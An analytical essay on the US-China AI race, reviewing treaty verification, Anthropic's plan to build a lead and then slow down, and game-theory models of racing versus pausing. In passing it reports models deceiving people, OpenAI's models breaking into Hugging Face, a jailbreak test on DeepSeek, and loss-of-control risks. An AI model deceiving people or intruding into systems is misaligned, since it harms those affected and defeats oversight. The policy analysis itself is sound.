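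Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor than AI in general, though they accept that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. A superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and a country could keep those apart from the computers that run its military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could add to the evidence. Checks don't have to be perfect, since each side would rather keep the agreement as long as it is fairly confident that the other is complying.

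Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also opposes racing but calls monitoring advanced AI development "extraordinarily difficult" because the work goes on inside commercial clouds. He seems to be right that a photograph of a data centre doesn't reveal what its owners are training. Gains in efficiency also make monitoring harder. By his figures, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, fell from $4.6 million that year to $450,000 in 2022. Such a model was no longer at the frontier by then, so very large data centres could still reveal a frontier project for some time. But Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. A treaty might therefore be easiest to verify in its early years.

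Intentions can also change. Verification helps here because it tracks what a government does, not what it intends, and a government that changed its mind would have to start building or training something. But a country that already owned large data centres might not have to build much, and if progress is as sudden as the case for racing assumes, the other side could have very little warning. Verification therefore doesn't fully answer the objection, which is most serious in the world that Katzke and Futerman describe.

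Their answer on enforcement has a related weakness. They expect that fear of war would be enough to make states comply with the agreement, so their argument relies on the threat of attack both to make the race dangerous and to enforce the treaty. If a Chinese attack on American data centres is unlikely, racing is safer than they suggest and the treaty is weaker.

Finally, a government may think superintelligence is a fantasy and still want AI for hacking, targeting and intelligence. Katzke and Futerman would leave such systems to separate agreements, and they point out that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But they also want their treaty to cover projects that develop frontier general-purpose systems, and companies already sell such systems to businesses and armed forces. Mythos, for example, came from an ordinary commercial developer.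 This objection also stands, because unless the two sides can agree where a normal product ends and a superintelligence project begins, a government could break the treaty while believing it was only improving its software.

### The triple risk and China's intentions

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list war and loss of control as risks of a race and add a third, that the United States could race and lose.

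They are more cautious on war than Katzke and Futerman. Policymakers who have never seen superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Cyberattacks might not destroy the programme. But governments might change their minds if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves, and the United States did risk nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

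Rendall and colleagues also describe less dramatic routes to war. Governments might let AI make part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis believing they would win, and one of them might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. More tension over Taiwan, which produces many of the world's advanced chips, would make such a crisis more likely. None of these risks requires superintelligence, so they are easier to believe in than a preventive strike on a laboratory.

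People who put the technology's own dangers first base their argument about loss of control on the claim that a developer who ignores safety can build very capable AI faster and more easily. In a race, the least cautious developer may therefore finish first and decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such forecasts are guesses about systems nobody has built, but they make it hard to justify treating the risk as zero.

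The risk of being overtaken is a weaker reason against racing. It counts against racing only if an American sprint would make China speed up. If China is already going as fast as it can, American restraint makes losing more likely. What China is trying to do now therefore matters a great deal.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see little of the secrecy and few of the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China isn't obviously talking or acting in public as if it wanted to get there first. They quote the scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying came from technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation. The United States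 doesn't consistently act as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, gives evidence that points partly the other way. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Beijing also dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, but it kept mandatory security assessments, which delayed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot Ernie by about six months. These facts are consistent with Beijing wanting to lead in AI generally and accepting some delay to keep control of it, but they offer little evidence about superintelligence.

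The evidence is thin on both sides. Rendall and colleagues rely largely on public statements and other people's commentary, and they themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Abiri warns that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque. Some physical evidence suggests that China is not racing to build superintelligence, since the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity in 2025 and a superintelligence project would be hard to hide. But export controls helped cause China's shortage. A lack of chips may be what is stopping China from racing, in which case its present behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do with more of them.

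Rendall and colleagues expect that China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing. That is a reason both to avoid provoking China and not to rely on its restraint. Some of what they recommend would make sense even if China did nothing in return. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Similarly, an American laboratory that learned how to make AI reliably follow its makers' intentions could publish the method, since an accident in China would endanger Americans too. The drawback is that a more controllable system is also more useful to the Chinese armed forces.

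### Giving up safeguards for speed

Governments more often decide whether to drop a safety rule than whether to build superintelligence. Abiri calls the policy of giving up oversight to win the race "Regulation Sacrifice." The policy makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, that the rules would have caused long delays, and that being first adds more security than dropping the rules takes away.

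As evidence against a lasting lead, he cites a ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The figures are old, and such votes are a poor measure of skills like hacking.

He claims too much about lost time. He cites the American drug regulator, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, after it gained clear deadlines and more resources. This shows that better procedures make reviews faster, but a 9.9-month review of every frontier model would still use up most or all of a lead measured in months.

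Abiri is more convincing on security, where he considers three periods from Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023. In the near term, within about a year, the main danger is cheap deception and hacking. In May 2023, for example, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved American share prices. Abiri wants labels that record where a picture came from. He also wants online platforms to disclose how they choose what to show, and to be liable if they ignore foreseeable harm. These rules can help platforms detect fakes, though they can't stop a foreign intelligence service from making them. They would barely slow the training of a frontier model, so a government could adopt them and still race a rival to build advanced AI.

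In the medium term, one to three years, Abiri worries most about biological weapons. The safeguards include tests of models before release and checks by companies that make DNA to order. A lead over China in AI offers little protection against a terrorist group, which can use any country's model. American testing rules don't apply to Chinese open-weight models, and Abiri can only recommend international coordination to deal with them. Checks on DNA orders seem more robust, since they can catch an attacker whichever model the attacker used.

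Abiri's long-term concern is advanced AI that its developer can't recall or repair once it is in use, so any safety work has to be done beforehand. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need the most capable models to learn how to make them safe. Abiri answers that researchers already have full access to today's models and still can't stop them from deceiving people. He would let research continue in stages, as biologists did after a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where they agreed to resume genetic experiments under strict containment rules. That example is encouraging but not a very close parallel, because the biologists were not competing with a hostile power.

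Supporters also say democracies must build such systems first to give them good values. Abiri replies that a rival could copy the system and change it, as users did with Meta's LLaMA model after its weights leaked in March 2023. This is a good argument against racing with poor security, but a developer that could protect its weights might still benefit from being first.

### If progress is gradual

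Katzke and Futerman say their conclusion depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If AI instead spreads through the economy as earlier industrial technologies did, other states can probably keep rough military parity. The first state to build superintelligence then gains no decisive advantage, which removes the main reason to race for it.

If AI advances gradually and gives no country a decisive lead, some of the reasons to fear the race weaken. A rival has less cause to attack, developers have more time to find faults, and no small group suddenly becomes more powerful than the rest of its country. But there is little reason to expect governments to prefer mutual restraint to a modest lead, so they may end up in an ordinary arms race, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma but has lower stakes. Abiri's worries about deception and biological weapons remain, as do the risks of automated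 nuclear decisions and misjudged strength that Rendall and colleagues describe. These are good reasons to keep particular safeguards, but they don't show that the technology's own dangers always outweigh the danger of a rival acquiring it.

AI could also improve fast enough for a six-month lead to matter in hacking while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Mythos looked rather like an example of this. In that case, a government can benefit from being ahead without giving its rival enough reason to risk a war. It may also lose control of a system that does serious damage but couldn't defeat an army. Katzke and Futerman address their argument to people who believe in a decisive advantage. Bessent comes close to that belief when he says that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, so he needs to answer their argument. But a government that mainly wants better hacking tools next year could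 accept everything Katzke and Futerman say about superintelligence and still pursue those tools.

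## Keeping a lead in order to slow down

Amodei thinks both dangers are serious and declines to rank them. He wants the United States to widen its lead over China by limiting China's access to chips and its distillation of American models, and then use part of that lead to make AI safer. His company, Anthropic, could profit from both parts of the plan. The limits hold back cheaper Chinese competitors, and safety rules would apply to Anthropic's American competitors as well as to Anthropic.

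### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two ways the rivalry could develop. In one, Washington stops chip smuggling, closes foreign data centres to Chinese developers and curbs distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, so China does not match that year's best models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China makes up for this gap by putting its models to use faster in its economy and armed forces, and it sells cheap data centres and models to the rest of the world.

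Anthropic argues that a large lead is good for safety as well as for power. Like Brundage, it expects companies in a close race to cut corners, and it adds that governments may hesitate to regulate them. It also considers Chinese developers less careful, noting that only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. It cites a test in which an American government centre used a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these developers and chose the evidence, and R1-0528 is now an old model, but the jailbreak results come from the government rather than from Anthropic.

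If Chinese developers keep publishing powerful models with weak safeguards, a longer lead would also delay terrorists' access to them. Defenders would have a year or two to prepare instead of a few months. Denial would therefore reduce misuse even if American companies never slowed down.

The May paper doesn't say that they should. In its favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, and Anthropic also wants democracies to adopt AI faster. Anthropic expects the lead to give them "breathing room" to set rules, but the paper doesn't say how much of the lead anyone would give up. A government with a large lead can slow down and still be ahead, but it can also decide not to slow down.

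### How Amodei would spend the lead

In September Amodei proposed using some of that lead to slow down. AI progress had sped up since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models give them plenty to study. He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time well.

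Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need the government's permission, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the policy writer Aditya Sinha reports that Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

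In November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* summarises what each would require:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine the models, and the government can block any it considers unsafe.
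3. Evaluators with employee-like access work inside the companies.
4. Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. Companies meet set safety thresholds before they make their models more capable.

Amodei wants individual states to remain free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. To keep China behind in the meantime, he supports three bills in Congress, which thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* names as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

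Anthropic has started to follow parts of this framework voluntarily. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, and Global News interprets the gap as a sign of pressure from investors. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the second essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut.

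Competition at home probably explains some of the gap too. Lotz quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic's nearest competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half of Anthropic's advantage. If that competitor carries on at full speed, the country's lead over China doesn't shrink, but AI as a whole doesn't become much safer either. The frontier slows only if the leading companies slow down together, and that is when the national lead starts to shrink.

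### The lead as a budget

Amodei writes that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead" their companies have over authoritarian states. If the United States slows down by more than that, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake it. His reasoning amounts to a budget:

months available for caution = lead − margin the government insists on keeping

Amodei's limit sets the margin at zero, so the United States slows down until China has caught up. A real government would want to keep some of the lead, if only because nobody can measure it exactly. The margins in the table are invented. Its two leads are seven months, which is close to recent estimates, and 18 months, which is the middle of the range in Anthropic's favourable scenario.

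| Lead (months) | Margin to keep (months) | Left for caution (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 18 | 3 | 15 |
| 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 18 | 18 | 0 |

A government that has a seven-month lead and keeps a three-month margin can delay for four months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Even a lead of 12 to 24 months would allow a delay of a year or two only if the government used all of it. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown could give developers the time they need without sacrificing the American lead. For that to be true, either denial has to keep adding to the lead as the slowdown uses it up, or China has to slow down too.

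If the margin a government insists on keeping equals its whole lead, it has no room to slow down, however large the lead is. Extending the lead from 7 months to 18 then does nothing for safety. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to pace development. He presumably means that they should build up the lead before using some of it to slow down. But a government that took the phrase as a permanent rule would never slow down, because every month of caution would make the lead smaller than it could have been.

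The budget also assumes that each month of American delay shortens the lead by a full month. The lead shrinks less if Chinese developers depend on learning from American models, because they then slow down too. If each month of American delay holds China back by half a month, the lead shrinks by only half a month, and the four months in the second row become eight. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that pacing would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

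Waiting periods show how fast a rule could use up a lead. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as without it. If a company trains four frontier models a year and gets no help from AI during each wait, it loses about half a day of progress for every day of waiting. Four waits of 60 to 90 days would set it back four to six months a year, most of a seven-month lead, while Anthropic's 14-day waits would set it back about one month. These are upper limits, because researchers could still use older models during the wait. But a gentler rule also gives people less time to check the new model.

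None of this shows that the time would be enough. Amodei believes developers can make AI safe if they are careful, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. thezvi complains that Amodei gives no reason for this and doesn't explain how Anthropic would notice if the belief was wrong. If safety takes ten years of research, four months or even fifteen is too short, and the case for a mutual halt becomes stronger.

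### Other ways to act on both dangers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also try to reduce both dangers, but they don't rely on a large lead. Their plan combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under the deterrence part, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each great power threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to bring dominance. A power might begin with spying and covert attacks on a training run and, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. Nonproliferation means keeping chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists. Competitiveness includes making more chips at home, in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply, and bringing AI into the armed forces. When the paper came out, Wang was running Scale AI, which sold services to AI developers and the Pentagon, so he had a stake in the competitiveness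 part.

Under Anthropic's plan, the American lead gives safety researchers time to work. Hendrycks and colleagues would gain that time through deterrence, because a state that expects sabotage has less reason to race. Their plan doesn't require any government to give up months of its lead voluntarily. But deterrence works only if each side can see what the other is building, which Abiri thinks is extremely difficult.

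Anthropic expects an "overwhelming AI advantage" to deter aggression, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect that trying to gain one would provoke an attack. Whether a large lead deters or provokes a rival probably depends on what the lead consists of. China might tolerate American business software that is 18 months ahead of its own, but it would have much more reason to act if an American system with the same lead were rapidly improving itself.

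Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the American think tank Institute for Progress, are closer to Amodei. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they want to extend the lead over China to gain time to manage risks and leverage in negotiations. But they are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They advise preparing for it by deciding in advance at what point automated AI research would become severely dangerous. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

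They also argue that managing risk could help the United States compete. If AI causes serious disruption and the government has done nothing, angry voters may push politicians into crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Those could reduce the country's lead far more than a few well-chosen rules would. Nobody knows how likely such a backlash is, but the argument should appeal even to someone like Bessent, who cares most about the rival and already worries about local opposition to data centres.

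Many safety measures may barely reduce the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%, starting from a tenfold American advantage in compute. If that means a 2% loss of effective compute, the advantage falls from 10 times to 9.8. The estimate is rough and doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown, but the United States could probably adopt most rules on testing and reporting now, without waiting for a longer lead.

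### When a lead is large enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, visited Washington and heard several people say that stricter chip controls and action against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the obstacle is mostly psychological. Evaluations had shown Chinese models behind American ones throughout the previous year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up or even winning.

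Qian argues that when the gap between models doesn't justify the fear, people point instead to China's electricity, researchers or data. These advantages are often weaker than they sound. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into much AI without more advanced chips. Some prominent researchers have gone back to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Developers in both countries train largely on data from the same internet, and only about 1.1% of it is in Chinese.

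Qian expects the margin to rise whenever the lead does, which would make "get ahead first" a permanent argument against slowing down. Anthropic's own paper partly supports this worry, because its favourable scenario has a growing lead but no date or number at which the United States starts using that lead to slow down.

But the margin doesn't have to rise. A government could fix it in advance, based on the lead's purpose. If the main fear is a Chinese model that finds flaws in American software, the margin might be the time it takes to repair the most important systems after an American model has found the flaws. If repairs take three months, the government could use any lead beyond that for caution, and Congress could write the rule into law. A later Congress could repeal it, but would at least have to explain what had changed.

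Some of the fears Qian describes are also poor reasons to refuse a slowdown. Many people worry that China is better at putting AI to use, even though the best models are American. But if use matters more than having the best model, as Estes argued, the United States would lose less by giving up months of its lead in models to slow down.

### Who writes the rules

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. In his newsletter, Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay the company's stock-market listing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* is harsher, charging that the rules would strangle new companies because only large, established developers could afford to comply.

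Critics have a good case on the evaluators. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Sinha points out that those supervisors work for the regulator, whereas Anthropic chooses and contracts its own evaluators. Karpf notes that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which would give Accenture a strong reason to keep its client happy. According to thezvi, the companies are also giving evaluators less access than full employees have, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

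Amodei partly answers this in his second essay. Under his proposal, the government could block a model, and a company that obeyed the law could still face lawsuits and stricter state rules. Companies seeking protection don't usually ask for that. Sinha adds that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which weakens the claim that the company controls its regulators. Neither reply helps a small competitor that can't afford the audits. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most newcomers, but it would also miss the cheaper open-weight models that the American testing order already leaves out.

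A lead allows the same slowdown whoever writes the rules, so Congress could set the thresholds and pay the evaluators itself. A harder problem is that Anthropic's investors would gain from denying China advanced AI even if the slowdown never happened. Denial is also easier to win support for in Washington. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Trump attacked Amodei's call to slow down but agrees with him that China mustn't catch up. A government could easily adopt the chip controls and drop the rest, which would widen the lead without using any of it to slow down.

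### How China might respond

Beijing regards pacing as a way to contain China. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes an editorial in the state-backed Global Times which said that Amodei really wanted to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also criticised his September essay. These critics are right about part of the plan, since Amodei openly wants China to stay behind and asks Washington to stop sales to China of powerful chips and the machines that make them. Sinha counts three paragraphs in the essay on chips and one sentence on sharing with Beijing information about incidents.

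The Global Times also said that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. A state newspaper has obvious reasons to say so, but Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they recommended that American laboratories share safety methods with China. The United States can still share those methods while denying China chips, but the denial makes it harder for Beijing to believe that the offer is about safety.

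China could also retaliate. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. It has less drastic options than the attacks on data centres that Katzke and Futerman fear. In 2025 Beijing agreed to keep supplying rare earths, metals that the United States needs for guided missiles and drones, in return for lower tariffs. It could cut off the supply again. American data centres also use many Chinese components, so a trade war over chips might slow their construction and shrink the lead that the controls were meant to widen.

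Anthropic replies that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. This makes some sense, since even Dodge and Hochberg think China wants an agreement partly because it is behind. But the same lead makes the United States less willing to stop. Events in September 2026 modestly support Anthropic's view. The White House took steps to set up an incident hotline with China while American chip controls were still in force, so denying China chips evidently doesn't rule out all cooperation.

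But Amodei eventually wants much more than a hotline. His model for a joint speed limit on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. Satellites could count missile launchers, but Sinha objects, much as Abiri does, that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside a data centre. Evaluators inside the companies might be able to, but both China and the United States would have to let them in.

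China would need a reason to agree to that. Anthropic expects the lead to give Washington leverage, but chip controls are useful in a negotiation only if Washington is prepared to relax them. If Beijing expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it gains little by accepting inspections and may as well try to catch up. Washington could offer some chips in exchange for inspections and a shared limit on the pace of AI development. The extra chips would also shrink the American lead, so Washington could make this offer only if it were willing to give up some of that lead.

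## What formal models say about when to race

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A modeller of an AI race gives each country a payoff for every combination of choices and looks for stable outcomes, in which neither country could do better by changing only its own choice. The payoffs are guesses, so no model can prove that the United States should race, but a model can show what someone has to believe to recommend racing.

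### How many rivals, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that much later work builds on. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses its safety level. Taking more care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, so a level of 0.6 means a 40% chance of one. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

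More rivals usually mean more danger. If enmity is 1, differences in skill matter about as much as differences in care, and no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero.

More knowledge can raise or lower the risk. At full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's skill, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. At half that enmity, the risk is about 56% when each team knows only its own skill and 42% when all skills are public. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now compare their models constantly, so the cases with some knowledge are more relevant.

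### When a pause serves a country's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to two states that can each either race to superintelligence or pause. They argue that a state acting only in its own interest can do best by pausing. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

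The model has four variables:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the frontrunner's advantage over the laggard in computing power, research progress and economic size. It is 0 at parity.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is the harm a disaster does to each country, measured against a safe win worth 1.
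- Technological uncertainty (σ) determines how easily the laggard can win despite the gap.

A country gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if either of them causes a disaster. A winner that paused is always safe. A winner that raced has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of disaster, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If s is a country's own safety level and r is its rival's, then:

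expected payoff = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a country's odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). When σ = 0.1, this raises an even chance of winning to 82%. The table gives one country's payoffs when neither country leads and W = 1.

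| C | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

When C is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues call any case in which a race is the only stable outcome *Preemption*. When C is 3, the countries are in *Trust*, the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. A government should then pause only if it sees at least a 48% chance that its rival will too, which is much higher than the one-in-nine chance in Katzke and Futerman's illustration. When C is 10, the countries are in *Safe Harmony*, where pausing is better whatever the rival does.

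Two thresholds separate these worlds. Let B = (1 − s)/σ, with s at 0.85, and let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. A country will join a rival that pauses if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × Q − 1

and will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × Q − 1

At parity the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Both rise with Q, so the laggard, whose rival is likely to win, is harder to persuade to pause than the frontrunner. A large enough gap between the two therefore creates a fourth world, *Subversion*, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The next table shows the values of C that produce each world, with W and σ unchanged.

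| Gap (frontrunner's chance if both make the same choice) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50%) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 (73%) | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 (88%) | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Greater fear of disaster always moves the countries towards a pause, and so does a smaller prize. If W falls to 0.7 at parity, the two thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also moves the countries towards a pause, because cutting corners then improves a country's chances less. With σ at 0.2, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2.

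The capability gap has mixed effects, which matters for Amodei's plan to build a lead and then slow down. A leader with a gap of 0.2 is more willing to pause, but the pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and the laggard may exploit it by racing. This outcome, called subversion, is bad for a leader that cares mostly about winning, but the chance of disaster is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

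The word "pause" is misleading, however, because here it means slow, careful development that never fails, which is much easier to accept than a ban. In the formula the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them builds superintelligence even if both pause, and it is then perfectly safe. If careful development still failed 5% of the time, the payoff from pausing together when C is 3 would fall from 0.50 to about 0.33. Because one country always builds superintelligence, σ measures how much luck there is in the race. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the formula doesn't include that doubt.

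They also claim that governments increasingly see a high C. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year. This evidence shows concern, but not that any government has crossed a threshold. President Trump has also revoked the American executive order on AI safety that they list as progress. Because C is measured against the value of winning, a government's C falls if it comes to care more about beating China, even if it fears disaster as much as before.

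### Why a worse disaster might not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, the size of a possible disaster has no effect on when countries deploy AGI. Let V be the value of an AGI that works, π the probability that it works, D the cost of a disaster to each country and I the cost of deployment. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the payoffs are:

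deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

waiting while the rival deploys = −(1 − π)D

A country deploys once the first payoff exceeds the second. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels, and the threshold is V = I/π.

A nuclear first strike is different because a country that holds back survives. Waiting is then worth 0, so a strike is better than waiting only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is above 0, which gives a threshold of V = [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Suppose π is 0.8 and I is 1. If D is 10, the nuclear threshold is (1 + 2)/0.8, or 3.75. If D is 100, it is (1 + 20)/0.8, or 26.25. The AGI threshold is 1/0.8, or 1.25, in both cases. Raising D, the harm from a war or an AI disaster, therefore makes a first strike less attractive but doesn't delay AGI deployment.

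The nuclear formula also gives the value at which deploying AGI breaks even. Tan calls the range between the deployment threshold of 1.25 and this break-even value the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it. For example, if V is 2 and D is 10, deploying is worth −1.4, but letting the rival deploy is worth −2. A larger D widens the region because it raises the break-even value without changing the deployment threshold.

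All this depends on the assumption that a country's waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of disaster. To test it, let the chance of disaster be q if the country waits. The threshold becomes:

V = [I + (1 − π − q)D]/π

When q is 20%, the same as the risk from deploying, the threshold is still 1.25. If D is 100, the threshold doubles to 2.5 when waiting lowers the risk to 19%, and rises to 13.75 when waiting lowers it to 10%. So D drops out only if waiting has no effect on the risk, and when D is very large, even a one-percentage-point reduction raises the threshold a great deal.

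Tan's own assumptions suggest waiting would often help. In his model, safety improves with research time, but he compares the two payoffs as if the rival deployed at the same moment. A rival some way behind would deploy later, and therefore more safely. If it had 10% more research time, the risk would fall from 20% to about 17%, and with D at 100 the threshold would rise to about 5.

The difference also explains much of Tan's disagreement with Roussel and colleagues. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses at parity while its rival races lowers the risk from 15% to about 12%, because the careful country sometimes wins anyway. If C is large enough, that reduction makes pausing worthwhile even if the rival keeps racing. Tan would reply that his model starts with the race already under way. He draws the same contrast with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual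 restraint can be stable if countries choose it beforehand. The distinction is fair, but it means Tan assumes the rival will deploy, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

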